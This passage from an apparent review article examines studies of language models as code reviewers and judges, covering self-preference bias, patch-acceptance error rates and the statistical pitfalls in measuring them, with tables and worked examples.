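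Zhang and colleagues compared verdicts by difficulty, but their measure, accuracy, makes the results hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 judged human solutions less accurately as problems got harder. On its own solutions, accuracy fell and then rose again for the hardest problems, which the researchers take as a sign that it can recognise its mistakes. But nearly all of a model's programs for the hardest problems are wrong, and if 95% of them are, a reviewer that rejects everything is 95% accurate. The same rise appeared when DeepSeek-V3 judged programs by weaker models, where correct rejections made up most of its accurate verdicts. Showing that a reviewer detects bugs, rather than just rejecting most programs, would require its recall and false-alarm rate at each level of difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 also called its own solutions correct more often than those of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, but the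 two sets weren't matched for correctness.

### Solving a problem but failing to fix a program

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared how well models solve problems with how well they repair wrong solutions to the same problems. They collected about 3,000 submissions by seven users of Codeforces, another contest site, and matched wrong submissions with the same user's later correct version. Three GPT-5 models tried either to solve the problem from scratch or to repair the wrong submission with as few changes as possible. GPT-5.1 did both tasks with and without its reasoning mode. The success rates below are averages over the study's four groups of submissions, weighted by group size.

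| Model | Solved from scratch | Repaired with few changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 90% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 89% |

Models were less likely to succeed when repairing a wrong program than when solving the problem from scratch, even though the prompt said the program was wrong and included the contest site's verdict. The exception was GPT-5.1 with reasoning on submissions that needed only small changes. It repaired 95% of these and solved 93% of the problems from scratch. A prompt tuned to keep more of the original code lowered GPT-5.1's repair rate in three of the four groups.

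Gu and colleagues had found a similar gap. The models they tested tried to repair wrong programs without being told which test had failed, and in most cases a fresh attempt at the problem was more likely to succeed. Repair was most successful with DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, but even there it did better than a fresh attempt on only 35 of 81 problems.

This suggests that a model's ability to write a correct program is a poor guide to how well it can work with someone else's faulty one. It is weaker evidence about finding bugs, because the models in Stoica and colleagues' study never had to decide whether a program was wrong. The limit on changes also ruled out some correct solutions. Codeforces problems are common in training data, so some of the success from scratch may come from memory, which helps less with a user's unusual mistake.

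### Claude 5.5 reviewers on 90 Django patches

The most detailed evidence on how current models review larger programs comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Shen and Zhang work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has a model review every code push. Three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, each reviewed the same 90 patches to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Each model reviewed every patch once at each of three effort settings, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before answering.

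AI agents wrote the 90 patches to resolve reported issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All 90 passed the benchmark's own tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels marked 55 as wrong. The reviewers could see the issue and the whole repository, and could write and run tests. They had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix.

The table shows their errors. Its middle column leaves out 32 wrong patches whose labels are in doubt.

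| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Accepted without the 32 doubtful patches (of 23) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 13 (57%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 9 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 8 (35%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 12 (52%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 11 (48%) | 3 (9%) |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 9 (39%) | 3 (9%) |
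| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 17 (74%) | 2 (6%) |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 12 (52%) | 7 (20%) |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 11 (48%) | 4 (11%) |

At every setting, the reviewing model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches and rejected few correct ones. With more effort, it accepted fewer wrong patches. Opus did this without rejecting any more correct ones, so the improvement probably didn't come only from a greater readiness to reject patches.

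The patch accounted for 56% of the variation in which bugs the reviewers caught, while the reviewer's model and effort level together accounted for 5%. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, rejected 27 of the wrong patches at high effort, and Opus rejected 29 at medium effort. Both rejected 22 of the same patches. Some patches are evidently hard for all three models, which come from the same company and may share gaps in knowledge.

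Shen and colleagues tested whether Opus remembered the official fixes, though they didn't measure solve rates. Given only the text of an issue, Opus reproduced on average 67% of the lines that the official fix had changed and that didn't already appear in the issue. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced all of these lines. Opus accepted wrong patches more often when its review drew on memory of the fix (34 of 48, or 71%) than when it didn't (54 of 117, or 46%).

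This doesn't show that memory makes a reviewer worse. Much-discussed issues may be harder to review. The agents that wrote the patches may also have remembered the official fixes, so their wrong patches on those issues would be near copies with a small flaw. Either would produce the pattern even if Opus didn't use its memory. The 165 reviews of wrong patches also cover only 55 patches, three times each, so a few difficult patches can strongly affect the percentages.

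Effort explains at most part of the difference. Reviews that drew on memory were more common at low effort, when Opus accepted more patches anyway. But when Shen and colleagues split the patches by the separate memory test, Opus falsely accepted those with a fully remembered fix more often at every effort setting. At low effort, it accepted 79% of the wrong patches whose fix it fully remembered and 54% of the others. With medium effort the two shares were 64% and 27%, and with high effort they were 57% and 31%. The sorting was uncertain. Repeating the memory test would have moved 7 of the 54 patches to the other group, and other instances of Opus flagged reviews as relying on memory, without a human checking their work.

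If the effect is real, the reviewer probably compares the patch with the fix it remembers and accepts the patch because the two look similar. It would then be failing at the comparison despite having the right answer. Memory of a fix is also a poor proxy for solve rate. A model could reproduce a well-known patch without being able to solve a new issue of the same difficulty, or it could solve an issue differently from the official fix. To test whether being able to solve an issue helps, each reviewer would have to attempt the same issues several times, with each attempt graded by the stronger tests.

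The labels are a more serious problem, because the stronger tests derive from the official fix and may check behaviour that the issue never mentions. When Opus classified the 55 wrong patches, it judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6. It judged the behaviour unclear for 14 and not required for 32, and the other 3 had no failing test to assess. Most of the wrong patches that reviewers accepted were among those 32. A reviewer that accepts such a patch may be correct according to the issue, which is the only specification it was given.

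Leaving out those 32 patches lowers false acceptance to between 35% and 74%, as the table shows. With only 23 wrong patches left, the advantage of high effort over low is no longer statistically supported for any model. Shen and colleagues also changed eleven labels after collecting the reviews, which can bias labels towards the reviewers' verdicts. Their main conclusions about effort were the same under the original labels.

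In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer named the defect that made it wrong. Some of these reviewers may have excused a real bug, as GPT-4 did with the capital consonants, and others may have correctly decided that the issue didn't ask for the missing behaviour. Either way, the number of false acceptances overstates how often reviewers missed a defect.

The study provides no evidence about self-preference. The reviewers saw each patch as an anonymous change, and the experiment never compared a model's own patches with others'.

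### Vulnerable programs returned to their writers

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found that models usually flagged their own vulnerable code when asked to review it. Five models wrote programs for 50 tasks in which security matters. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind the analysis tool they used, checked the programs with a solver that searches for an input that would trigger a vulnerability. A typical case is a C program that multiplies two numbers to decide how much memory to reserve, without checking that the result fits in the available digits. The researchers then asked each model to review its own provably vulnerable programs for security problems, and the models flagged 70 of 89 (79%).

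Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models know about these vulnerabilities but fail to apply that knowledge when writing code. If so, models may still catch vulnerabilities in review that they overlook when writing. Reminding the models about security while they wrote only lowered the share of programs with a vulnerability from 64.8% to 60.8%.

But the experiment, as described, had no safe programs as controls, so the 79% may reflect a low threshold for reporting problems more than skill at finding them. This is especially so because asking a model to look for security problems encourages it to report some. Testing safe versions of the same programs, with the missing check added, would have settled this.

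The study also didn't have models review each other's code. Detection ranged from 12 of 18 programs for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large, but each model reviewed a different set of programs, so Mistral may be a better reviewer, may flag code more readily, or may write vulnerabilities that are easier to see. The results also don't show whether other models would have found more than 70 of the 89 vulnerable programs. A model can detect most of the vulnerabilities in its own code and still show self-preference, since the same reviewers might have flagged all 89 programs if the code had come from somewhere else.

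Blain and Noiseux also report the 79% alongside the rate at which models write vulnerable code, 55.8%, which comes from a larger set of 500 tasks and seven models. Even on the same tasks, the two percentages would measure different things, since the 55.8% is a share of all programs written and the 79% is a share of the vulnerable ones.

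## Choosing between two answers when the right one is known

In a forced choice, unlike in Blain and Noiseux's experiment, a model chooses between its own program and another model's. A model that often picks its own may simply write better programs, and hidden tests can show whether it does.

When a judge chooses its own program and only that program passes the tests, researchers call the choice legitimate self-preference (Mahbub and Feng say "harmless"). When the judge chooses its own program and only the other one passes, they call it harmful self-preference. If both programs pass or both fail, the tests don't favour either choice. These labels record what the judge chose and whether it was right. They don't imply that the judge chose the program because it had written it.

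### Stronger models choose their own answers more often

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice factual questions, of which they used 1,000) and MBPP+ (short Python tasks).

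The judge replied with a single letter to choose one of the two answers or call a tie. It saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it chose a different answer each time, the result was a tie. If it chose an answer once and called a tie once, the chosen answer won.

Chen and colleagues calculated three rates from these verdicts:

- self-preference ratio = pairs in which the judge chose its own answer / all pairs
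- legitimate ratio = correct choices of its own answer / all choices of its own answer, using only pairs with exactly one right answer
- harmful propensity = pairs in which it chose its own answer although only the other was right / all pairs in which only the other was right

Here is an invented judge that compares its programs with a rival's on 100 tasks.

| Which program is right | Tasks | Judge chooses its own |
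|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's | 30 | 27 |
| Only the rival's | 10 | 6 |
| Both or neither | 60 | 7 |

The self-preference ratio is 40/100, or 40%. The legitimate ratio is 27/33, or 82%, and the harmful propensity is 6/10, or 60%. So a judge can usually be right when it picks its own program and still pick its own program on most of the tasks where that program is the wrong one.

The legitimate ratio also depends on the rival. Suppose the rival is stronger, so that it alone is right on 30 tasks and the judge alone is right on 10. If the judge behaves as before, it chooses its own program correctly 9 times and wrongly 18 times. Its legitimate ratio falls to 33%, while its harmful propensity stays at 60%.

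On code, the eleven judges chose their own program in 7% to 37% of pairs. Judges that solved more of the tasks chose their own program more often (a correlation of 0.77) and were better at picking the right one (0.90). Both correlations were 0.80 for mathematics, and they were 0.82 and 0.71 for facts. As with *JudgeBench*, these correlations are across models, not tasks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that when strong models prefer their own answers, they mostly have good reason to. On code, the legitimate ratio was 90% for Qwen2.5 32B and 81% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. In mathematics it reached 98%. But most of the competing answers came from weak models. When Llama 3.3 70B chose its own program over one by Mistral 7B, it was right 97.5% of the time. It was right only 31% of the time when it chose its own over GPT-4o's, and nine of the eleven judges were right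 less than half the time in that comparison. The high averages are therefore not a reliable guide when a model chooses between its own code and a stronger model's.

### Harmful choices by strong models

Strong models often chose their own answer even when it was wrong. In mathematics, the rate of such choices, called harmful propensity, rose from about 57% for the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to 86% for the largest. On factual questions, it rose from 30% for Llama 3.2 3B to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with ability.

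The pattern is much weaker on code. Gemma 2 27B had the lowest rate, at 40%, and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest, at 68%. The far smaller Llama 3.1 8B was at 65%, and the newer Llama 3.3 70B was at 44%.

Some of these figures rest on very few cases, since a strong model rarely fails where a weak one succeeds. Qwen2.5 72B's harmful propensity in mathematics was 100% against each of the five weakest rivals and about 50% against the other two. The published 86% is an average that gives all seven rivals equal weight, regardless of how many problems each contributed. On code, Qwen2.5 72B's 90% against Mistral 7B could be nine tasks out of ten.

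Chen and colleagues also note that large models' harmful propensity on code (roughly 50% to 75%) is well above their overall self-preference ratio (under 40%). This comparison is unfair because the overall ratio includes all the pairs in which both programs were right, and a sensible judge calls those ties.

The two rates also cannot come from the same set of verdicts. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B chose its own answer over GPT-4o's in 1.2% of pairs, or 6 out of 500. Its reported harmful propensity against GPT-4o is 36.3%, but no fraction with six or fewer harmful choices rounds to that figure. Perhaps the two calculations handled ties differently. The harmful rates may still be useful for comparing judges, but not for comparison with the overall ratio.

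Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped most on code, where it can trace what a program does. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful propensity fell from 65% to 21%, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 50% to 30%. Versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length had still lower rates on code, between 5% and 16%. The gains were smaller on factual questions, where a judge can't work out a fact it never learned. Qwen2.5 32B's rate fell from 76% to 57%, and its long-reasoning counterpart's was 56%.

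The long-reasoning models judged their own answers, not those of the original models, so part of the improvement may come from differences in the mistakes being judged. Still, the single-letter verdicts are a poor guide to current code review, where the reviewer usually reasons at length and often runs the code.

### The Evaluator Quality Baseline

Harmful propensity counts only questions that the judge got wrong, so the selection argument applies here too. A model that misunderstood a task may reject the correct program because of that misunderstanding, regardless of who wrote the incorrect program.

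Roytburg and colleagues designed their substitution test, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, to measure this. For code it works as follows:

1. Take a task on which the judge's program fails and another model's program, the reference, passes.
2. Show the judge both programs and record the probability that it votes for its own, averaged over the two orders.
3. Find other models whose programs also failed the task. Put each of them in the place of the judge's program, against the same reference, and average the probabilities that the judge votes for them.
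4. Subtract the second figure from the first.
5. Repeat for every such task and test whether the average difference is above zero.

If s(A, B) is the probability that the judge votes for A over B, then for each task

d = s(own wrong program, reference) − s(another's wrong program, reference)

and the test statistic over N tasks is

t = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √N)

For example, suppose the judge wrote the faulty `longest_run`, the reference is a correct version, and two other models wrote functions that fail in other ways. The judge gives its own function a 40% chance of being better than the reference. It gives the other two 30% and 34%, which average 32%, so d is 8 percentage points. The table adds three more invented tasks.

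| Task | Vote for own wrong program | Vote for others' wrong programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `longest_run` | 40% | 32% | +8 |
| Second task | 25% | 27% | −2 |
| Third task | 51% | 45% | +6 |
| Fourth task | 36% | 36% | 0 |
| Average | 38% | 35% | +3 |

The judge gives 38% of the vote to its own wrong programs and 35% to wrong programs it had no part in, so favouritism could explain only the 3-point difference, not the full 38%. The standard deviation of the differences is about 4.8 points, so t is 3 / (4.8 / 2), or about 1.3, which is too small to rule out chance. With the same average and spread over 100 tasks, t would be about 6.3, and the difference would be clearly significant.

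Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 queries from nine datasets, with 16 models as judges. Only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant. Two of the eleven judges still showed a significant excess in mathematics, seven did on facts, and seven did on code.

The baseline also changed which models appeared biased. On code, Qwen2.5 3B had the highest raw score, voting for its own wrong programs 50.1% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong programs about as often, so its excess was −0.4 points. It was close to guessing, which looked like self-preference in the raw score. Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lower raw scores, 25.8%, but the largest excess, 10.3 points.

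In the paper by Roytburg and colleagues, the 89.6% fall in measured self-preference is the average reduction in the judge's vote for its own wrong answers. Their summary for general readers instead describes it as the share of reported instances without a sign of true self-preference. These are different measures, because the baseline can account for most of that vote and still leave a significant excess, as it did in half of the findings.

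A reduction of this kind also partly reflects how bad the judge is. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 5 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. The reduction is 91% (from 55 to 5) if it votes for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, but only 50% (from 10 to 5) if it does so 5% of the time. The judge's preference for its own answers is 5 points in both cases, so the excess in points is more informative than the percentage removed.

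### Are the wrong answers comparable?

The test assumes that a judge unaffected by authorship would find both wrong answers equally convincing. But Roytburg and colleagues match the answers only on both being wrong, so one program may fail the hidden tests on a single edge case while the other solves the wrong problem.

This matters most for strong judges, because their rare failures tend to be subtle. If the substitutes come from weaker models, their mistakes may be easier to see, and the strong judge would then seem to favour itself. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy as substitutes. Averaged over mathematics, facts and code, Qwen2.5 72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points and Qwen2.5 32B's from 11.6 to 3.9. They consider these results consistent with the main ones, and the standard error is large, at almost 4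 points. But we would expect such a drop if unequal substitutes had inflated the excess for strong models.

The opposite error probably occurred in the summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study. GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more than for its own. Those summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though both were worse than the reference. This difference in quality could explain the entire result, which looks like a bias by GPT-4 against itself.

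A stricter check used only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, and the results were broadly similar. The check suits multiple-choice questions, where two models can pick the same wrong letter and differ only in their reasoning. Programs have no exact equivalent, so the closest match would be two programs that return the same wrong output on every test.

Shared blind spots can inflate the excess, but subtracting the baseline can also remove real self-preference. If a judge favours its own programs because it recognises a familiar style, and other models write in nearly the same style, it will also favour their wrong programs, and the subtraction will cancel much of the effect. Excluding substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference to the results, which rules out this problem for a style shared only within the family, but not for one common to most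 models. The test also covers only tasks the judge failed, so it can't detect a judge that prefers its own program when both programs are correct. Such a preference could affect which of two working patches a team merges.

Roytburg and colleagues also use the judges' uncertainty to argue that the votes are mostly noise, but this evidence adds little. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of each judge's votes, which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Judges were about as uncertain when their own wrong answer was in the pair as when another model's was (a correlation of 0.85). But a 60% vote and a 40% vote have the same entropy, so a judge that gave its own wrong answers 60% and everyone else's 40% would be equally uncertain about both while strongly favouring itself.

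Code accounts for only 922 cases in the main results, about 4% of those listed, with 45 to 147 per judge. All of them come from MBPP+, whose tasks are short functions. The judges again gave their verdicts without reasoning.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with reasoning, which gives a second test of Chen and colleagues' remedy. The next table compares the two studies on code, with the excess in percentage points.

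| Judge | Harmful propensity, verdict only | Harmful propensity, after reasoning | Excess over baseline, verdict only | Excess over baseline, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 21% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 35% | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 33% | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 42% | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Reasoning removed two thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's harmful choices, but the excess due to self-preference was tiny even before reasoning, so the improvement came almost entirely from better judging. The excess also shrank for three of the other four models, and only Llama 3.3 70B's was still significant after reasoning.

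Roytburg and colleagues call the effect of reasoning inconsistent, mainly because of their results in subjects other than code. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5 14B's excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points with reasoning. Their code results are more favourable to reasoning as a remedy, but the runs with reasoning covered two to four times as many cases per judge, so the tasks being compared aren't identical.

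### Measuring self-preference without an answer key

Many questions have no hidden tests. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure self-preference on open-ended requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, without paying people to grade the answers and without penalising a model for writing good answers and then choosing them.

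Twenty models each answered 100 requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and Yang and colleagues averaged the two scores. They treated two answers as equally good if their averages were no more than 0.25 apart. Each of the twenty models then judged such pairs in both orders.

The measure of bias is again the difference between two rates. One is the share of equal pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The other is the share of equal pairs written by two other models in which the judge chose, in both orders, the answer that Yang and colleagues named as the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points.

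Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −22.9 points. The quality of a model's answers had no clear relation to its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324, for example, wrote some of the best answers and had a bias of only 2.4 points.

Pairing answers with equal scores is a sensible way to keep writing ability out of the measure if the scores are accurate. But GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues treat as negligible. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable because Yang and colleagues had picked close cases.

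Random scoring errors should largely cancel out, but a consistent difference in taste won't. Claude's result could mean that Claude scores its own answers harshly, or that GPT-5 and Gemini rate them more highly than Claude does.

A more basic flaw is that subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer serving once as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, it chooses the target in exactly one of the two entries, whatever its reason for preferring that answer. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A random sample of the pairs would give the same result on average.

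Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer, and its own answers are always the longest. It chooses its own 100% of the time and the target 50% of the time, so the method gives a bias of 50 points even though the judge ignores authorship. The subtraction does correct for a judge whose choice changes when the order changes. Detecting a preference for length that other models share would require a neutral judge's choices on the same pairs, the approach *Style, Not Self* takes with code.

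A model can also show a bias near zero because it barely distinguishes between the answers. Llama 3.2 3B's choice nearly always changed with the order of the answers, so it chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the target equally rarely. To identify such models, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. They set aside the seven models that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, including Llama 3.2 3B, which picked it 51% of the time.

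They also tested two remedies on four models with a strong positive bias. Having the judge reason before its verdict sometimes raised the measured bias slightly. Having it choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. The measure mixes self-preference with ordinary taste, so a change in either could explain these results.

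The method has hardly been tried on code, which made up only three of the 100 requests. For programs, hidden tests could replace the two scoring models. Two programs that pass every test are equally correct as far as the tests can show, but one may be clearer or faster, so a judge may have good reason to prefer it.

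## Experiments that pair every writer with every reviewer

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled in the two-by-two table with two real models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They ran Claude through Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex, and they call GPT-5.5 "Codex".

### Claude and Codex on 116 contest problems

The tasks were medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. According to Xiang and colleagues, all of them were released after both models' training cutoffs, so neither model could have memorised a solution. The writer produced a complete Python program. The reviewer then received the problem and the draft, without being told who had written it, and returned a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. The reviewer couldn't run code. Hidden tests scored both the drafts and the final programs.

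Here are the numbers that passed, out of 116 in each cell.

| | Claude's drafts | Codex's drafts | Total of 232 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 106 (91.4%) | 83 (71.6%) | 189 |
| Reviewed by Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 104 (89.7%) | 210 |
| Reviewed by Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 98 (84.5%) | 194 |
| Total with review | 202 | 202 | |

The choice of reviewer seems to matter more than whether the writer and reviewer are the same model, although Codex improved its own drafts and made Claude's worse. Claude's reviews ended in 210 correct programs and Codex's in 194, a difference of 16. Same-model pairs produced 204 correct programs (106 + 98) and cross-model pairs 200 (96 + 104), a difference of only 4. Xiang and colleagues don't report these totals, which are sums of their results.

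The two-by-two formula gives an interaction of (91.4 + 84.5) / 2 − (82.8 + 89.7) / 2, or about +1.7 percentage points. These are pass rates, so the positive sign means the models did slightly better with their own drafts. The difference between the two reviewers is 6.9 points.

An interaction this small could easily be due to chance. Based on the published counts, the 4-program difference has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 programs if we treat the results for the two writers as independent, so the true interaction could lie anywhere from about −4 to +7 points. The results show no sign that same-model review is worse, but the experiment is too small to rule out a modest disadvantage.

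Xiang and colleagues report no test of this interaction. They compare the two cross-model pairings (96 against 104, not a significant difference) and present the comparison as relevant to the interaction. But any gain or loss from using a different model is present in both pairings, so it cancels out.

The two writers' totals were equal after review, although Claude's drafts had started 23 correct programs ahead of Codex's. Whether the final program was correct seems to have depended much more on which model wrote the final version than on which model wrote the draft.

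### Fixes and breakages

The pass rate after review reflects both the drafts that the reviewer fixed and the drafts that it broke. The next table shows the fixed drafts as a share of those that failed before review, and the broken drafts as a share of those that passed.

| Reviewer | Claude's failing drafts fixed (of 10) | Codex's failing drafts fixed (of 33) | Claude's passing drafts broken (of 106) | Codex's passing drafts broken (of 83) |
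|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 (30%) | 26 (79%) | 3 (3%) | 5 (6%) |
| Codex | 3 (30%) | 21 (64%) | 13 (12%) | 6 (7%) |

Applying the two-by-two formula to each half of this table shows that same-model reviewers fixed 8 percentage points fewer of the failing drafts and broke 4 points fewer of the passing ones. Models would produce this pattern if they were reluctant to change their own code. The overall pass rate would show little of this effect because the two differences would largely cancel.

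The evidence for such reluctance is weak, though. The two reviewers fixed the same number of Claude's drafts, so the whole difference in fixes comes from five of Codex's drafts. Claude's ability to solve more of these problems is also a simpler explanation for both halves of the pattern.

Claude failed only 10 of the 116 tasks on its own, so it must have solved at least 23 of the 33 that Codex failed. It could have fixed Codex's drafts for those tasks by writing solutions it already knew. Codex didn't have this advantage when it reviewed its own drafts, because it had failed all 33 tasks.

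The same reasoning applies to the 13 working programs of Claude's that Codex broke. Codex, working alone, had failed between 23 and 33 of the 106 tasks that Claude solved. If Codex had broken programs at random, only about 3 or 4 of the 13 would be on those tasks. If nearly all 13 are, Codex probably broke them because it lacked the skill to recognize a correct solution, not because it was biased against another model's code. Xiang and colleagues have released the results for each task, so anyone could check this by comparing the 13 breakages with Codex's own results. One attempt per task gives only a rough measure of solve rate, but it would be enough to distinguish 4 such tasks from 13.

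Luck also accounts for some of the changes. A model that ignored its earlier draft and tried the problem again would turn some failures into passes and about as many passes into failures. Claude's review of its own drafts fits this pattern, with 3 fixes and 3 breakages. Codex fixed 21 of its own drafts and broke 6, so reviewing them must have helped.

Some of that gain may not come from finding bugs. In one case that Xiang and colleagues describe, Codex left code fences (the marks that set off code in a chat reply) around its program, and the test system couldn't read it. Claude removed the fences and the program passed. Xiang and colleagues don't say how many of Codex's 33 failures had this cause. If several did, the 71.6% understates how many problems Codex can solve, and each reviewer's number of fixes overstates how many bugs it found.

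The instructions probably caused some of the breakages. A reviewer had to write out a whole program even if it had found nothing wrong, and the prompt told it to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs. Jin and Chen's reviewers rejected more correct code when the prompt asked for a repair, and in this experiment every review could produce one. One of Claude's working programs found the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. Codex replaced the list with a heap, and the new version failed. Claude also broke one of its own working programs by changing how it handled a boundary case. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should first decide whether to change anything, and keep the writer's structure by default.

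They also suggest that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude makes small repairs. But they didn't measure how much code the reviewers changed, and their table of cases lists their example of Claude's approach, a small repair to a data structure, as Codex's review of its own draft. Of the cases where Codex broke its own code, the one they describe doesn't support the contrast well either, because Codex had only deleted a check that protected an edge case.

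Xiang and colleagues think Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself because it had already checked its work while writing, much as Lu and colleagues suggested for Qwen3. Claude took 86 seconds per draft, against 39 for Codex. This explanation fits the fact that Codex, too, fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 failures. If Claude's remaining mistakes came from blind spots peculiar to Claude, we might expect a different model to catch more of them than Claude did. But ten failures are very few, and Codex is the weaker solver, so its lack of skill could have offset a real advantage from being a different model.

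Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, got a similarly flat result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 other LiveCodeBench tasks. It passed 77% of them whether it had no review, criticised its own code, or got one review from a separate instance of the same model. They argue that self-criticism fails because writer and critic are the same model and make the same mistakes. However, they never tried a different model, so they can't distinguish this from a lack of skill. Their later results also count against it as a full explanation. When they added a second instance to challenge the reviewer's findings, and let the writer revise until the two agreed, the pass rate rose to 87%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The extra rounds of revision may account for some of that rise, but the model was able to correct at least some of its mistakes.

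No reviewed pairing in Xiang and colleagues' experiment did better than Claude working alone. For a team that must use Codex as the writer, the results favour Claude as the reviewer, probably because Claude is better at these problems. The results are no evidence that a reviewer helps simply by being a different model from the writer, since a different but weaker reviewer did harm. The problems were also short and self-contained, and the models reviewed each program once and couldn't run the code. A reviewer with tests could have found that its rewrite of the median program failed.

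### Eight judges on CoderEval

An experiment with two models gives only one estimate of the interaction between writer and reviewer. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues tested eight models from the DeepSeek Coder, CodeLlama and GPT families. Each model wrote functions for the Java and Python tasks in CoderEval, then judged every model's functions, including its own, as right or wrong. CoderEval's tests determined the correct verdicts. Crupi and colleagues first removed the tasks whose tests were plainly unreliable, such as those that an empty function could pass.

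They measured leniency with a bias coefficient. For judge J and writer G,

bias coefficient = (programs by G that J accepts − programs by G that pass the tests) / all programs by G

If a writer produces 100 programs, 40 of which pass, and the judge accepts 65, the coefficient is +0.25, or 25 percentage points. A positive coefficient means the judge overrates the writer. An inaccurate judge can still have a coefficient of zero if the number of wrong programs it accepts equals the number of correct programs it rejects.

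Crupi and colleagues regard five of the eight models as reasonably reliable judges. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each of the five overrated the others' Java functions and its own, with the figures for its own in bold.

| Judge | DeepSeek Coder 33B | CodeLlama 13B | CodeLlama 34B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | **24** | 29 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
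| CodeLlama 13B | 29 | **26** | 33 | 43 | 34 | 33 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41 | 41 | **37** | 46 | 42 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | **13** | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 24 | 30 | 21 | 35 | **41** | 30 |
| Average | 24 | 26 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 28 |

GPT-4 overrated its own functions by 41 points, more than it overrated any other model's. Part of this is expected, because GPT-4 is a fairly lenient judge and the other judges also overrated its functions by more than average. Adding its average as a judge to its average as a writer and subtracting the overall average (30 + 32 − 28) gives an expected figure of 34 points, 7 below the actual figure. By the same calculation, CodeLlama 13B rated its own functions 5 points lower than expected, and the other three models were within 1 point of their expected figures.

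The five judges overrated their own functions by 28.2 points on average and one another's by 27.8. As in the two-by-two table, the judges' and writers' averages cancel, leaving an interaction of less than half a point. Including the three weakest judges raises it to only 1.3 points. Each cell covers about 150 functions, so the figures for individual judges could be off by several points by chance.

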